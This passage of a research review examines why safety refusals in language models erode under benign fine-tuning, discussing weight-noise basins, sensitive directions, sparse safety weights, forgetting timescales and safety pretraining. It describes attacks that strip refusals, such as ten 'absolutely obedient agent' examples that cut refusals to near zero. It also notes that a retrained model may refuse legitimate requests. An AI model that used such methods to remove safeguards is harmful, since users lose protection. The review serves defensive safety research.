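Chen and colleagues compared random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions. They call the random directions "most-case" because nearly all of them gave the same result. They searched for a worst-case direction by taking gradient steps that increased the loss, rescaling the direction after each step to the length of a random one. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance tested along such a direction, so this test can't show which ability is more fragile. The results for fine-tuning directions fell between those for the other two kinds. The basin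 was narrower and steeper along the direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca than along a random one. Along a direction from fine-tuning on harmful data, safety collapsed while knowledge, maths and coding stayed intact.

They also measured how far various changes moved the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Change | Distance from the chat model |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight (their basin size) | 251 |
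| Return to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning stays well inside the basin and so preserves abilities, but the second row suggests otherwise. The base model is only about a tenth of the way to the edge, yet they left base models out of their tests because, they say, such models can't hold a conversation at all. If so, a model can lose everything that post-training added without coming near the edge of its random-noise basin.

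Guo and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned the same chat model on Alpaca at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Its harmful compliance rose from 7% to 64% in 25 steps. If the optimiser was AdamW, each step changed a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so no weight should have moved much more than 0.00125. This limit is less than half the random noise that Qwen can withstand.

The coding prediction also fails. In all three of Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning tasks, the same Qwen model kept a larger share of its coding score than of its refusals.

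Benign fine-tuning can damage a model more than random noise that moves the weights much further. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on C4, a collection of web text, and measured its loss on its original training text. Fine-tuning raised the loss from 3.05 to 4.90. Random noise raised it only to 4.62, even though it moved the weights 250 times as far. At equal distances, this contradicts their argument that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, which they base on the idea that training meant to improve a model should harm it less than noise does.

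Models that resist weight noise better sometimes, but not always, forget less in fine-tuning. A GPT-2 model trained with random noise added to its weights at every step withstood noise better afterwards and also forgot less. But a model trained with light dropout, which adds noise to its internal signals, withstood the largest weight noise better than the standard model (a loss of 4.97 against 7.41) and then forgot more when fine-tuned on C4 (10.42 against 8.53).

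They also prove a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. Let p be a model's average score under random noise of size σ, and D the distance that fine-tuning moves it. After fine-tuning, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 at a distance of 0.004 and to 0.02 at a distance of 0.01. The Alpaca run at the higher rate moved the model 3.1. The theorem is correct but promises almost nothing about real fine-tuning.

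### Sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain mathematically why random and trained changes differ so much. For a small change Δ to the weights, a behaviour loses roughly

½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. F describes how strongly the model's predictions for that behaviour respond to a small step in each direction. If a few directions account for nearly all the response, only the part of Δ along those directions does much harm. A random step of length η loses η²/2n times the sum of F's diagonal entries on average, where n is again the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 7 billion, a random step puts about one part in 7 million of its squared length into them.

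Fine-tuning could also start out by missing the sensitive directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t from weights θ₀, with initial gradient g, the change is approximately

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g,

where ∇g describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Even if g has no part along the sensitive directions, the second term can have one. Movement along them then grows as t², and since the loss depends on the square of that movement, the damage grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

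The checkpoints from Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs don't suggest a slow start followed by a sudden collapse. The median rise in harmful compliance only doubled between steps 25 and 50. However, the theorem concerns a quantity other than compliance, and it covers only an unspecified early stretch of training.

Better evidence supports the broader idea that fine-tuning can erode safety even when its first step looks harmless. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those from harmful training data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar examples still raised harmful compliance to 53%, compared with 76% for 100 random ones. Selecting examples with a second ranking method raised it to 67%. Avoiding the examples most similar to harmful data helped, but the model still lost most of its refusals.

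The theory applies to any behaviour, but Springer and colleagues measured F only for safety. In two small models, they confirmed that a few directions dominate. They also used the formula to score the weight changes from seven datasets. The score mostly distinguished the more dangerous datasets from the benign ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. They present the score as a way to predict trouble before it occurs, but a developer would have to fine-tune the model first, because the score uses the finished model's weights.

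Guo and colleagues compared refusals with answering SciQ science questions, and their results favour the view that safety is unusually fragile. They measured the 64 most sensitive directions for each behaviour in Llama's weight matrices. The top direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for SciQ. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sensitivity in a final-layer matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for SciQ.

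Both differences may have more ordinary explanations. Refusals mostly begin with the same few phrases, so 100 of them push the weights in similar directions, while 100 science answers have little in common. Any behaviour with a stock opening might look equally concentrated. The 11.2-fold rise starts from a very low level, because a model that is almost certain to refuse has almost no gradient on a refusal. The gradient grows as the model becomes less certain to refuse, so part of the rise may be another measure of the model refusing less often.

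### Small sets of weights

Some researchers attribute the fragility of safety to the small number of weights behind it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama-2-Chat by their importance for refusing and, separately, for answering ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary instructions, about 3% of them. When they set these to zero, the model answered most harmful requests but kept most of its accuracy on six tests of general ability. They got a similar result by removing about 2.5% of the ranks, the simple components that add up to a weight matrix.

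The set is small partly because it leaves out every weight that safety shares with ordinary answers. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusing, including the shared ones, general ability collapsed too. The six tests mostly measure reading, common sense and science, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still follow a word limit or keep to a format.

Benign fine-tuning seems to do its damage outside these safety weights. Wei and colleagues froze them and trained the rest of the model on Alpaca. After training on 100 examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests whether or not the top half of the safety weights was frozen.

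Later work still describes safety as sparse. According to *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total) from a preference-trained model into one without that training recovered over 90% of the safety performance. Random sets of the same size did not have this effect. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) says earlier studies show that safety relies on less than 1% of a model's parameters.

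But researchers who have looked for small sets of neurons or features behind other behaviours have found them too. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) reports sparse groups of neurons that mainly process and carry out instructions, and similar groups of experts, the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model switches between. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a distinct set of features for instruction following and could steer the model's answers with it. Shi and colleagues also got models to admit ignorance again by restoring selected neurons.

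Sparsity is therefore not unique to safety, although safety could still be sparser than other behaviours. We can't tell from the published percentages, because they measure different things (weights, neurons or features) and depend on each study's cut-off. A behaviour that relies on few weights also isn't necessarily fragile. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the damage depends on how much the new data changes the ones that the behaviour needs.

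### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety has its own region of weight space. Some defences against fine-tuning rely on this idea when they find a set of "safety directions" (a subspace) and remove any part of an update that lies in it. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters.

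1. They subtracted a base model's weights from the chat model's, which gives the total change from post-training. They also made a purer version by training base models only on safe answers.
2. They broke each change down into directions, ranked by size, and took the largest as the candidate safety subspace.
3. They fine-tuned the models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers.
4. They kept only the part of each update that lay inside the candidate subspace, and tested the result.

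Harmful updates overlapped with the subspace no more than maths updates did. Updates along its main directions had unusually large effects, but they improved maths as readily as they increased harm. The researchers also mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and maths performance fell together, so the removal did not affect safety selectively.

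They then measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models given only safety training, the maths update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did. These results count against a safety subspace, which post-training and harmful training should share because one raises safety and the other lowers it.

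These results are strong evidence against defences that filter out the largest post-training changes. They are weaker evidence against the findings of Guo and colleagues and Springer and colleagues on sensitive directions, because a direction in which post-training moved the weights a long way may not be one in which a small step destroys refusals. The comparison was again with maths, which the models had largely learned before post-training.

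Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping patterns of internal activity. Probes in Cao and colleagues' study separated such requests well, but both findings can hold because the methods measure different things. The overlap test compares the directions in which hidden states vary most, while a probe needs only one direction that separates the two kinds of request, even if it accounts for a tiny part of the variation.

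### Telling a late-training effect from a safety effect

A fair test would teach one model several new behaviours in the same stage of post-training, such as refusing harmful requests, refusing questions about a harmless subject like gardening, and opening answers to travel questions with a fixed sentence. Each behaviour would need the same number of examples, equally repetitive wording and the same initial probability. Researchers could then measure how much random noise each behaviour withstands, how much of the same benign fine-tuning it survives, how concentrated its sensitive directions are, and how few weights must change to remove it.

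If all three behaviours gave similar results, fragility would be a general feature of what a model learns late in training. If both kinds of refusal were fragile and the fixed opening was not, the weakness would be specific to declining to answer. That would fit the parallel between lost refusals and lost admissions of ignorance. There would be good evidence of a weakness specific to safety only if refusals of harmful requests failed well before refusals about gardening. One possible cause would be the harmful text a model saw in pre-training, which might make harmful answers unusually easy to bring back.

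The basin measurements so far tend to support a general effect rather than one specific to safety. Llama and Qwen have narrow coding basins, and Chen and colleagues found that models which process images had their widest basins for reading text in a picture and narrower ones for both safety and reasoning about charts. They suggest that later training produced both narrower basins. The curvature measurements by Guo and colleagues tend to support an effect specific to safety, but repeating them on refusals about gardening could show whether they reflect harmful content or only a stock refusal phrase.

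## Controlled experiments on how fast behaviour is lost and regained

Outsiders struggle to tell what determines how fast a commercial chat model forgets, because they rarely know exactly what went into it. Small models that researchers train from scratch avoid this problem. These models have no safety training, so researchers can use them to measure how fast a network loses behaviours unrelated to safety. They also allow a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning only suppresses a behaviour or also erases the underlying information from the network.

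### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current chat models, on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, so the finished sentence is 16 tokens long. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules, much as "good morning" and "hello there" are interchangeable greetings.

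After a million steps of pre-training, the researchers deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and went on training the model on sentences from the reduced grammar. They then tracked three things:

- They let the model write sentences and counted how often it used a deleted rule.
- They swapped one rule in a sentence for a deleted equivalent and measured how much the model's hidden state changed. A model that still treats the two as interchangeable should have nearly the same hidden state for both.
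- They gave the model sentences that began with deleted rules and tested whether it could still predict an ending that used the remaining ones.

The model's use of the deleted rules fell from about half to almost nothing early in fine-tuning. Its hidden states hardly changed then, and it could still use the deleted rules to predict what came next. The hidden states changed substantially, and this predictive ability declined, only after orders of magnitude more steps. A linear probe fitted on sentences without deleted rules could also still identify the symbol behind a deleted rule long after the model had stopped writing with that rule.

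The rules that produce the final tokens disappeared first, and those at the top of the hierarchy disappeared last. The time this took was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level of the rule. With three rules kept, this is 1.7 at the bottom level and 9 at the top, so the top-level rules lasted about five times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the signal in the new data. Deleting a low-level rule greatly changes which token is likely to come next, while deleting a high-level one changes it only slightly. They acknowledge that their derivation is strictly justified only for the bottom level. Still, one behaviour clearly eroded faster than another in the same run, for reasons unrelated to safety.

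### Halving the learning rate

The two kinds of loss depend differently on the learning rate. With the Adam optimiser, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the new data pushes a weight the same way at every step, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes vary randomly from batch to batch, most cancel and the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under steady pushes and to 1/η² under random ones.

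Suppose a behaviour stops once a steady push has moved certain weights by 0.01, and the information behind it decays once other weights have drifted randomly by 0.01.

| Learning rate | Steps until the behaviour stops | Steps until the information decays |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 40,000 |

Halving the rate doubles the time the model takes to lose the behaviour and quadruples the time it takes to lose the information. In a run of 20,000 steps, the model would lose both at the higher rate, but only the behaviour at the lower one.

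Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates (η) of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. The three curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against η times the number of steps, and the curves for the hidden states coincided when plotted against η² times the number of steps. The researchers also changed the loss so that it stopped penalising tokens the model had already made very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the hidden states decayed on the same schedule as before, so their decay doesn't come from continued suppression.

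A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed the internal decay, or prevented it if the pull was strong enough, but did not stop the suppression. This matches Kim and colleagues' finding on refusals that penalising large changes to the weights barely reduced harmful answers. A small change in the weights is enough to suppress a behaviour, and the gradient maintains that change despite the penalty.

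Random drift may also matter for instruction following. In the three tool-use runs by Joshi and colleagues, learning rate times the square root of steps (η√t) predicts the order of the IFEval losses, while learning rate times steps does not. The runs with η√t of 2.2, 4.5 and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ lost 3.4, 7.5 and 33.2 points respectively. The jump from 7.5 to 33.2 points is much too large for drift alone to explain.

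### Neglect or a steady push against refusing?

If refusals faded only because benign data contains no requests that need refusing, nothing would push steadily against them, so on this account they should fade on the slow timescale. But in the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, most of the loss came within 50 steps, while the harmfulness readout at the end of the request stayed intact. This speed looks like the fast timescale, which adds to the evidence that instruction-style data pushes against refusing.

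The evidence on how learning rate affects the loss of refusals is less clear. If a steady push were the only cause, harm would depend on the learning rate times the number of steps. It did not in the 2023 experiments on Llama-2-Chat. Of the two runs with the same product, the one with the larger η√t (the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps) did more harm.

The grammar experiment also differs from benign fine-tuning in how directly the new data contradicted the old behaviour. Every new sentence used a remaining rule where a deleted one would have served, whereas Alpaca contradicts refusals indirectly at most. The deleted rules were part of pre-training, so the experiment can't show whether late-trained behaviours are more fragile. It does show that a network can quickly drop even a behaviour that made up half of its pre-training.

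### French, Turkish and code formatting

To see whether the pattern holds for natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To check whether it still represented French internally, they compared its hidden states for real French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of hidden states became much more similar only after step 100, which suggests that by then the model was losing its ability to tell real French from shuffled French.

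Retraining on the bilingual documents produced similar results. A model retrained from step 100 regained its French almost at once, while one retrained from step 1,000 or later needed nearly as much training as a model trained only on English. The researchers also found similar results when they fine-tuned on French, and when they used English and Turkish, which have less structure in common.

The gap between the two losses was much smaller here than in the artificial grammar. The researchers tested the 1/η and 1/η² laws only on the grammar, so it isn't certain that the slow loss of French comes from random drift.

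The evidence for separate timescales was weakest in the experiment closest to the concerns of chat-model developers. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on Python code that always used one style of indentation or one way of formatting text. They showed separate timescales only "in limited cases", so formatting habits in real models may not follow the simple two-stage course of the deleted rules.

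### A limit on forgetting per step

Prashant and colleagues approached the speed of loss mathematically. They derived the loss-adaptive schedule, which protected instruction following better than calibration, from a limit on how much a model can forget in one step. Write η for the learning rate, L for the training loss on the current batch, and ΔL_old for the resulting increase in the model's loss on old tasks. Then

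ΔL_old ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. At small learning rates the first term dominates. If the loss on a batch is 4 instead of 1, the limit is about twice as high, and halving the learning rate brings it back down.

The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the weights stay within a bounded region during training, and that the network's activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives. It has three steps:

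1. Take any old example. A small change to the weights changes the log-probability of its answer by at most a constant times the size of the change, plus a constant times the square of that size.
2. In plain gradient descent, the size of the change is η times the size of the gradient. The gradient on a new example depends on the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the right ones, and a standard inequality limits this gap to √(2L).
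3. Put the two together and take the worst case over all old examples.

Because of the third step, the bound can't rank behaviours. It has the same constants for a refusal, a bulleted list and a fact about history, so it limits the loss of all of them equally. The actual change in an old answer depends, to a first approximation, on

−η (∇ log p_old · g),

where g is the gradient on the new data and ∇ log p_old is the direction that would make the old answer more likely. If the two are at right angles, the old answer barely changes. If they point the same way, the old answer becomes less likely as fast as possible. The proof replaces this product with the product of the two lengths and so discards the angle between them, but that angle is what determines which behaviour goes first.

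Which ability declines more varies between models, even though the same theorem covers both models tested here. After standard fine-tuning on facts about invented authors, Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on the MMLU knowledge exam and 9.4 on the IFEval instruction-following test, while Llama-3-8B lost 3.6 and 21.7.

It is also doubtful that the theorem explains why the schedule works. Prashant and colleagues proved it for plain gradient descent but trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients, so a high loss no longer means a proportionally larger step. In one of their control experiments, cutting the maximum allowed gradient size from 1 to 0.01 improved Qwen's average change on four general tests only from −9.6 to −8.3 points, as one would expect if AdamW largely undoes the cut. The schedule may help simply because it starts with small steps, since loss is usually highest early in training. A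 gradual start also preserved most of Llama-2-Chat's refusals in experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues.

### Elasticity and the size of the training data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that lost refusals are part of a general tendency to return to pre-training behaviour, called elasticity. It has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and rebound means that the further post-training has moved a model from that behaviour, the faster it returns.

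Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size has to share its capacity among several datasets, and it compresses best overall if it favours the largest. When a small amount of new data disturbs the balance, the fit to each old dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one:

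F ∝ |D_i| · ΔKL_i.

|D_i| is the size of dataset i, which corresponds to stiffness, and ΔKL_i is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

The formula has no term for safety or for the order of training. If a developer used ten times as many examples for instruction following as for refusals, refusals should erode ten times as fast, while instruction following should erode first if the amounts were reversed. However, the proof assumes that the model trained on all the datasets together, that compression is ideal, and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. Real fine-tuning comes after the earlier training and does not include the old data, so the formula is more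 useful for intuition than for predicting how fast a behaviour will erode.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base Llama models and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones (backward). Training backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The forward loss was higher by an average of about 20% for Alpaca, 13% for TruthfulQA and 6% for safety data. If safety were especially prone to reversion, one would expect safety data to show the largest gap, but it showed the smallest. This is only modest evidence, because the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable text.

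One test of rebound compared safety with the tone of film reviews. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The same was done separately with safe and then unsafe answers. In both cases, models with more positive or safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a little opposite training, then declined more slowly, and ended up worse than those of models with less. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training than in those with less.

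The results for film reviews resembled those for safety, which is good evidence that rapid reversal is not peculiar to safety. They are weaker evidence about benign fine-tuning, because the second stage trained the model on the opposite of what it had learned. The effect of model size, for example, may not carry over to benign fine-tuning. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on Alpaca, the 32-billion-parameter version ended up complying less with harmful requests than the 8-billion-parameter one.

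The rebound results are also hard to reconcile with the spring formula. More safety data should stiffen the spring and so slow the loss of the trained behaviour, but the models with more of this data lost it faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to a stronger restoring force, created because deeper alignment takes the model further from its stable pre-trained state. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of extra safety data hard to predict, because the data would both stiffen the spring and stretch it further. A more ordinary explanation for the fast initial fall is that a model with more positive training assigns negative reviews a lower probability, so its loss on them is higher and its first gradients are larger. This wouldn't explain why it ended up worse.

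### Spurious forgetting

A behaviour that disappears within a few dozen steps sometimes comes back just as quickly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this kind of loss "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They argue that the model still has the knowledge but has lost "task alignment", the ability to apply it to the task.

In their clearest experiment, they pre-trained a model on details about 100,000 fictional people, such as birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

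To find out whether the facts had survived, they took checkpoints from throughout the run, retrained each for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final checkpoint. The model must have kept the facts, because training on one fictional person's birthday can't reveal another's.

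The safety experiment follows the same plan on a tiny scale. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten steps on ten examples in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the examples is explicitly harmful, but Qi and colleagues had designed them to weaken safety, so this isn't benign fine-tuning. The share of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 0% to 99.8%. Zheng and colleagues then trained the model for ten epochs on ten of the original model's refusals of other harmful requests, and the share fell to 0.8%.

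That recovery is less impressive than it looks because AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. One of the ten refusals was to a question about how to evict a tenant legally, so the retraining may well have taught the model to refuse too much.

Ordinary tasks can also vanish and return. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn, without going back to earlier ones. These are the scores for three of the tasks, in per cent:

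| Task | Just after training on it | Lowest later score | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the tone of financial statements | 71.3 | 0.0 | 56.4 |
| Science questions | 59.3 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 65.3 | 21.3 | 27.2 |

The financial score dropped to zero after training on science questions, then rose to 62.4 after training on the next task, arithmetic. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model was answering in the wrong form, since even guesses among the right labels would sometimes be correct. The science score never recovered, and the arithmetic score barely did. By this test, some forgetting is spurious, but we can't assume that all of it is.

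Freezing the network's lowest layers reduced both kinds of loss. In the biography experiment, it raised accuracy on the old questions after training on the new ones from 11% to as much as 44%. In the safety experiment, freezing six layers cut the share of requests the model did not refuse from 99.8% to 1.2%. But the ten examples were meant to make the model obedient, so freezing may have just kept it from learning the new behaviour in ten steps. For the biographies, keeping 20% of the old questions in the training data worked better than freezing, with 77% accuracy.

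### A collapse that reverses without practice

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how facts can disappear and return even when the model never sees them again. They also used fictional biographies, but divided the people into two groups, each with its own half of the possible answers. Boston might be a possible hometown for group A, for example, but not for group B. They pre-trained a transformer on both groups, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

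Recall of group A's facts collapsed within a few dozen steps, partly recovered, and then slowly eroded. In the main model, recall fell to 12% at the lowest point, but for 86% of the facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in group A's half. The model had kept these facts and had only shifted towards answers from the other half. In a version with a more standard architecture, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later eroded to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

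The researchers explain this with a small mathematical model of memory:

1. All questions about hometowns look similar to the network, so each update for a new person also shifts its hidden states for everyone else.
2. At first, the new facts all need the same correction, towards group B's half of the answers. The hidden states for the old facts therefore move together, and group A's answers lose out.
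3. The network normalises its hidden states to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift gets in the way of the right answers, and training reverses it.
4. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up, and training doesn't reverse those.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. They got a similar result in OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model. Its recall of a set of real facts fell from 87% to 28% after 80 steps of fine-tuning on data about invented people. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall to 77%, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

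OLMo's recall of the old facts did not always recover by itself. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall kept falling and was 55% at step 400, although removing one direction brought it back up to 79%. The researchers think recall kept falling because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift continues to help with the new facts and training never undoes it.

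Refusals might resemble this second case, although this is speculative because the study tested only recall of facts. Every example in Alpaca trains the model towards answering, and that shift remains useful however well the model learns the individual answers, so nothing in the training would push the model to reverse it. This would fit the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, in which harmful compliance rose quickly and then stayed high.

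Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point of the collapse from step 34 to step 100, but each time the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by that point. A higher learning rate also made the collapse deeper. A researcher who tests two behaviours only at step 50 could therefore measure one at its lowest point and the other after it has recovered, and draw the wrong conclusion about which is more fragile.

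### Suppressed or erased?

Refusals seem to be among the cheapest behaviours to restore, at least on a test made up of harmful requests:

| Behaviour | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Ten refusals, ten epochs | 99% of requests refused |
| Answering questions about fictional people | One epoch on questions about other people | At least 96% correct |
| Classifying financial statements | None (training on arithmetic) | Most of the score returned |
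| Answering science questions | None (training on later tasks) | No real recovery |
| Writing French, after 100 steps of English | Bilingual text | Almost immediate recovery |
| Writing French, after 1,000 steps or more | Bilingual text | Nearly as slow as learning it anew |

The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues trained the biography model on questions about 50,000 people without looking for the smallest number that would work, and the two tasks in the middle of the table had no retraining of their own. Shi and colleagues used 60 training steps to restore much of a model's habit of admitting ignorance, so quick recovery isn't unique to safety either.

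Quick recovery is evidence of suppression only if the model could not have learned the behaviour just as quickly from scratch. The biography experiment meets this condition because the retraining data contained no information about the people in the test. The French experiment meets it too, since Luo and colleagues compared the model with one that had never learned French. In the artificial grammar experiment, the fine-tuned model had a large advantage over a new model on the higher-level rules but none on the simplest ones. A new model learned those in very few steps, while the fine-tuned model first had to undo the suppression.

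Refusing may be closer to the simplest rules, because it takes little more than a stock phrase and a way to recognise harm. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models already carry information about harmfulness and refuse many harmful requests. Ten examples might therefore be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it in post-training. A control would give the same ten examples to a chat model whose developers had left refusals out, and test both models on harmless requests as well. Without this control, the fast return of refusals is only weak evidence of suppression.

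Probes can't settle the question either. They show that a fine-tuned model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but not whether the link from that representation to refusal survives in some hidden form or the model has to relearn it.

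## Safety trained earlier or more robustly, then fine-tuned

Refusals survived harmless fine-tuning better when two groups of researchers changed how models learned them. One group put safety data into pre-training, and the other changed the objective of reinforcement learning. If refusals were fragile because of their subject matter, these changes should have made little difference. Possible reasons for the improvement are the stage at which the model learned to refuse, the amount of safety data, the variety of contexts in that data, and the margin by which the model prefers refusing to complying.

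### Safety data in pre-training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used the harmful passages to make three kinds of new training data:

- Rewritten passages, about 100 billion tokens in all, keep the facts but explain the risks.
- Refusal dialogues, made from the worst passages, show one speaker declining another's harmful request.
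- "Moral education" articles explain why such requests are harmful.

They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages. When the model writes an answer, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several partial answers and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then had nearly the same chat training, which included refusals, so the comparison model had ordinary, late safety training. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned every model on GSM8K and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

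| Stage | Ordinary pre-training | Safety pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 44% | 11% |
| After chat training | Near zero | Near zero |
| After GSM8K | 38.8% | 20.0% |

With SafeBeam, the last figure fell to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on GSM8K nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate. This implies that the rate started at about 10%, so "near zero" understates it.

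The first row suggests a different reading from theirs. After GSM8K, the ordinary model was almost back to its rate before chat training, while the safety-pretrained model was above its own. Fine-tuning may have removed most of the late safety training from both models, leaving the safety-pretrained one with safer underlying behaviour. This would fit the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, and would mean that safety pretraining had not made the late-trained refusals more durable. The comparison is rough, because the test before chat training used unfinished texts instead of requests.

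The damage to the ordinary model is also unusually large. Fine-tuning on GSM8K barely affected refusals in seven of the eight larger chat models that Cao and colleagues tested, so results from a small model with brief safety training may overstate the benefit.

Maini and colleagues also added the kinds of data one at a time:

| Pre-training data | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
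| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten passages and the articles together lowered attack success by 15.3 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. This suggests that variety of contexts helps, since most of the gain came from text that discusses harm without using the chat format of a refusal. But each step also added more safety data, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from the amount of data.

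Their test of training stage has a similar problem. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attack success was about 8% for the model that learned the warning tag in pre-training and about 30% for the one that learned it only in chat training. But the second model was also pre-trained on ordinary data, so the two differed in more than when they learned the tag.

### Does earlier mean more durable?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources the same and varied when they introduced safety data in a pre-training run of 600 billion tokens: at the start, after 20%, after 60% or never. Until then, the models saw only the safest web text.

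Introducing safety data earlier, and so using more of it, did not always produce the safest model. With ordinary text generation, the model that started after 20% of pre-training was the safest after an epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K. The result for the 60% start is less clear, because the paper's abstract groups it with the best results and a figure caption does not. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters in addition to the amount of data. However, their error ranges come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much a second pre-training run would differ. Every model given safety data also kept receiving it until the end of pre-training, so the experiment didn't test safety training that starts early and then stops.

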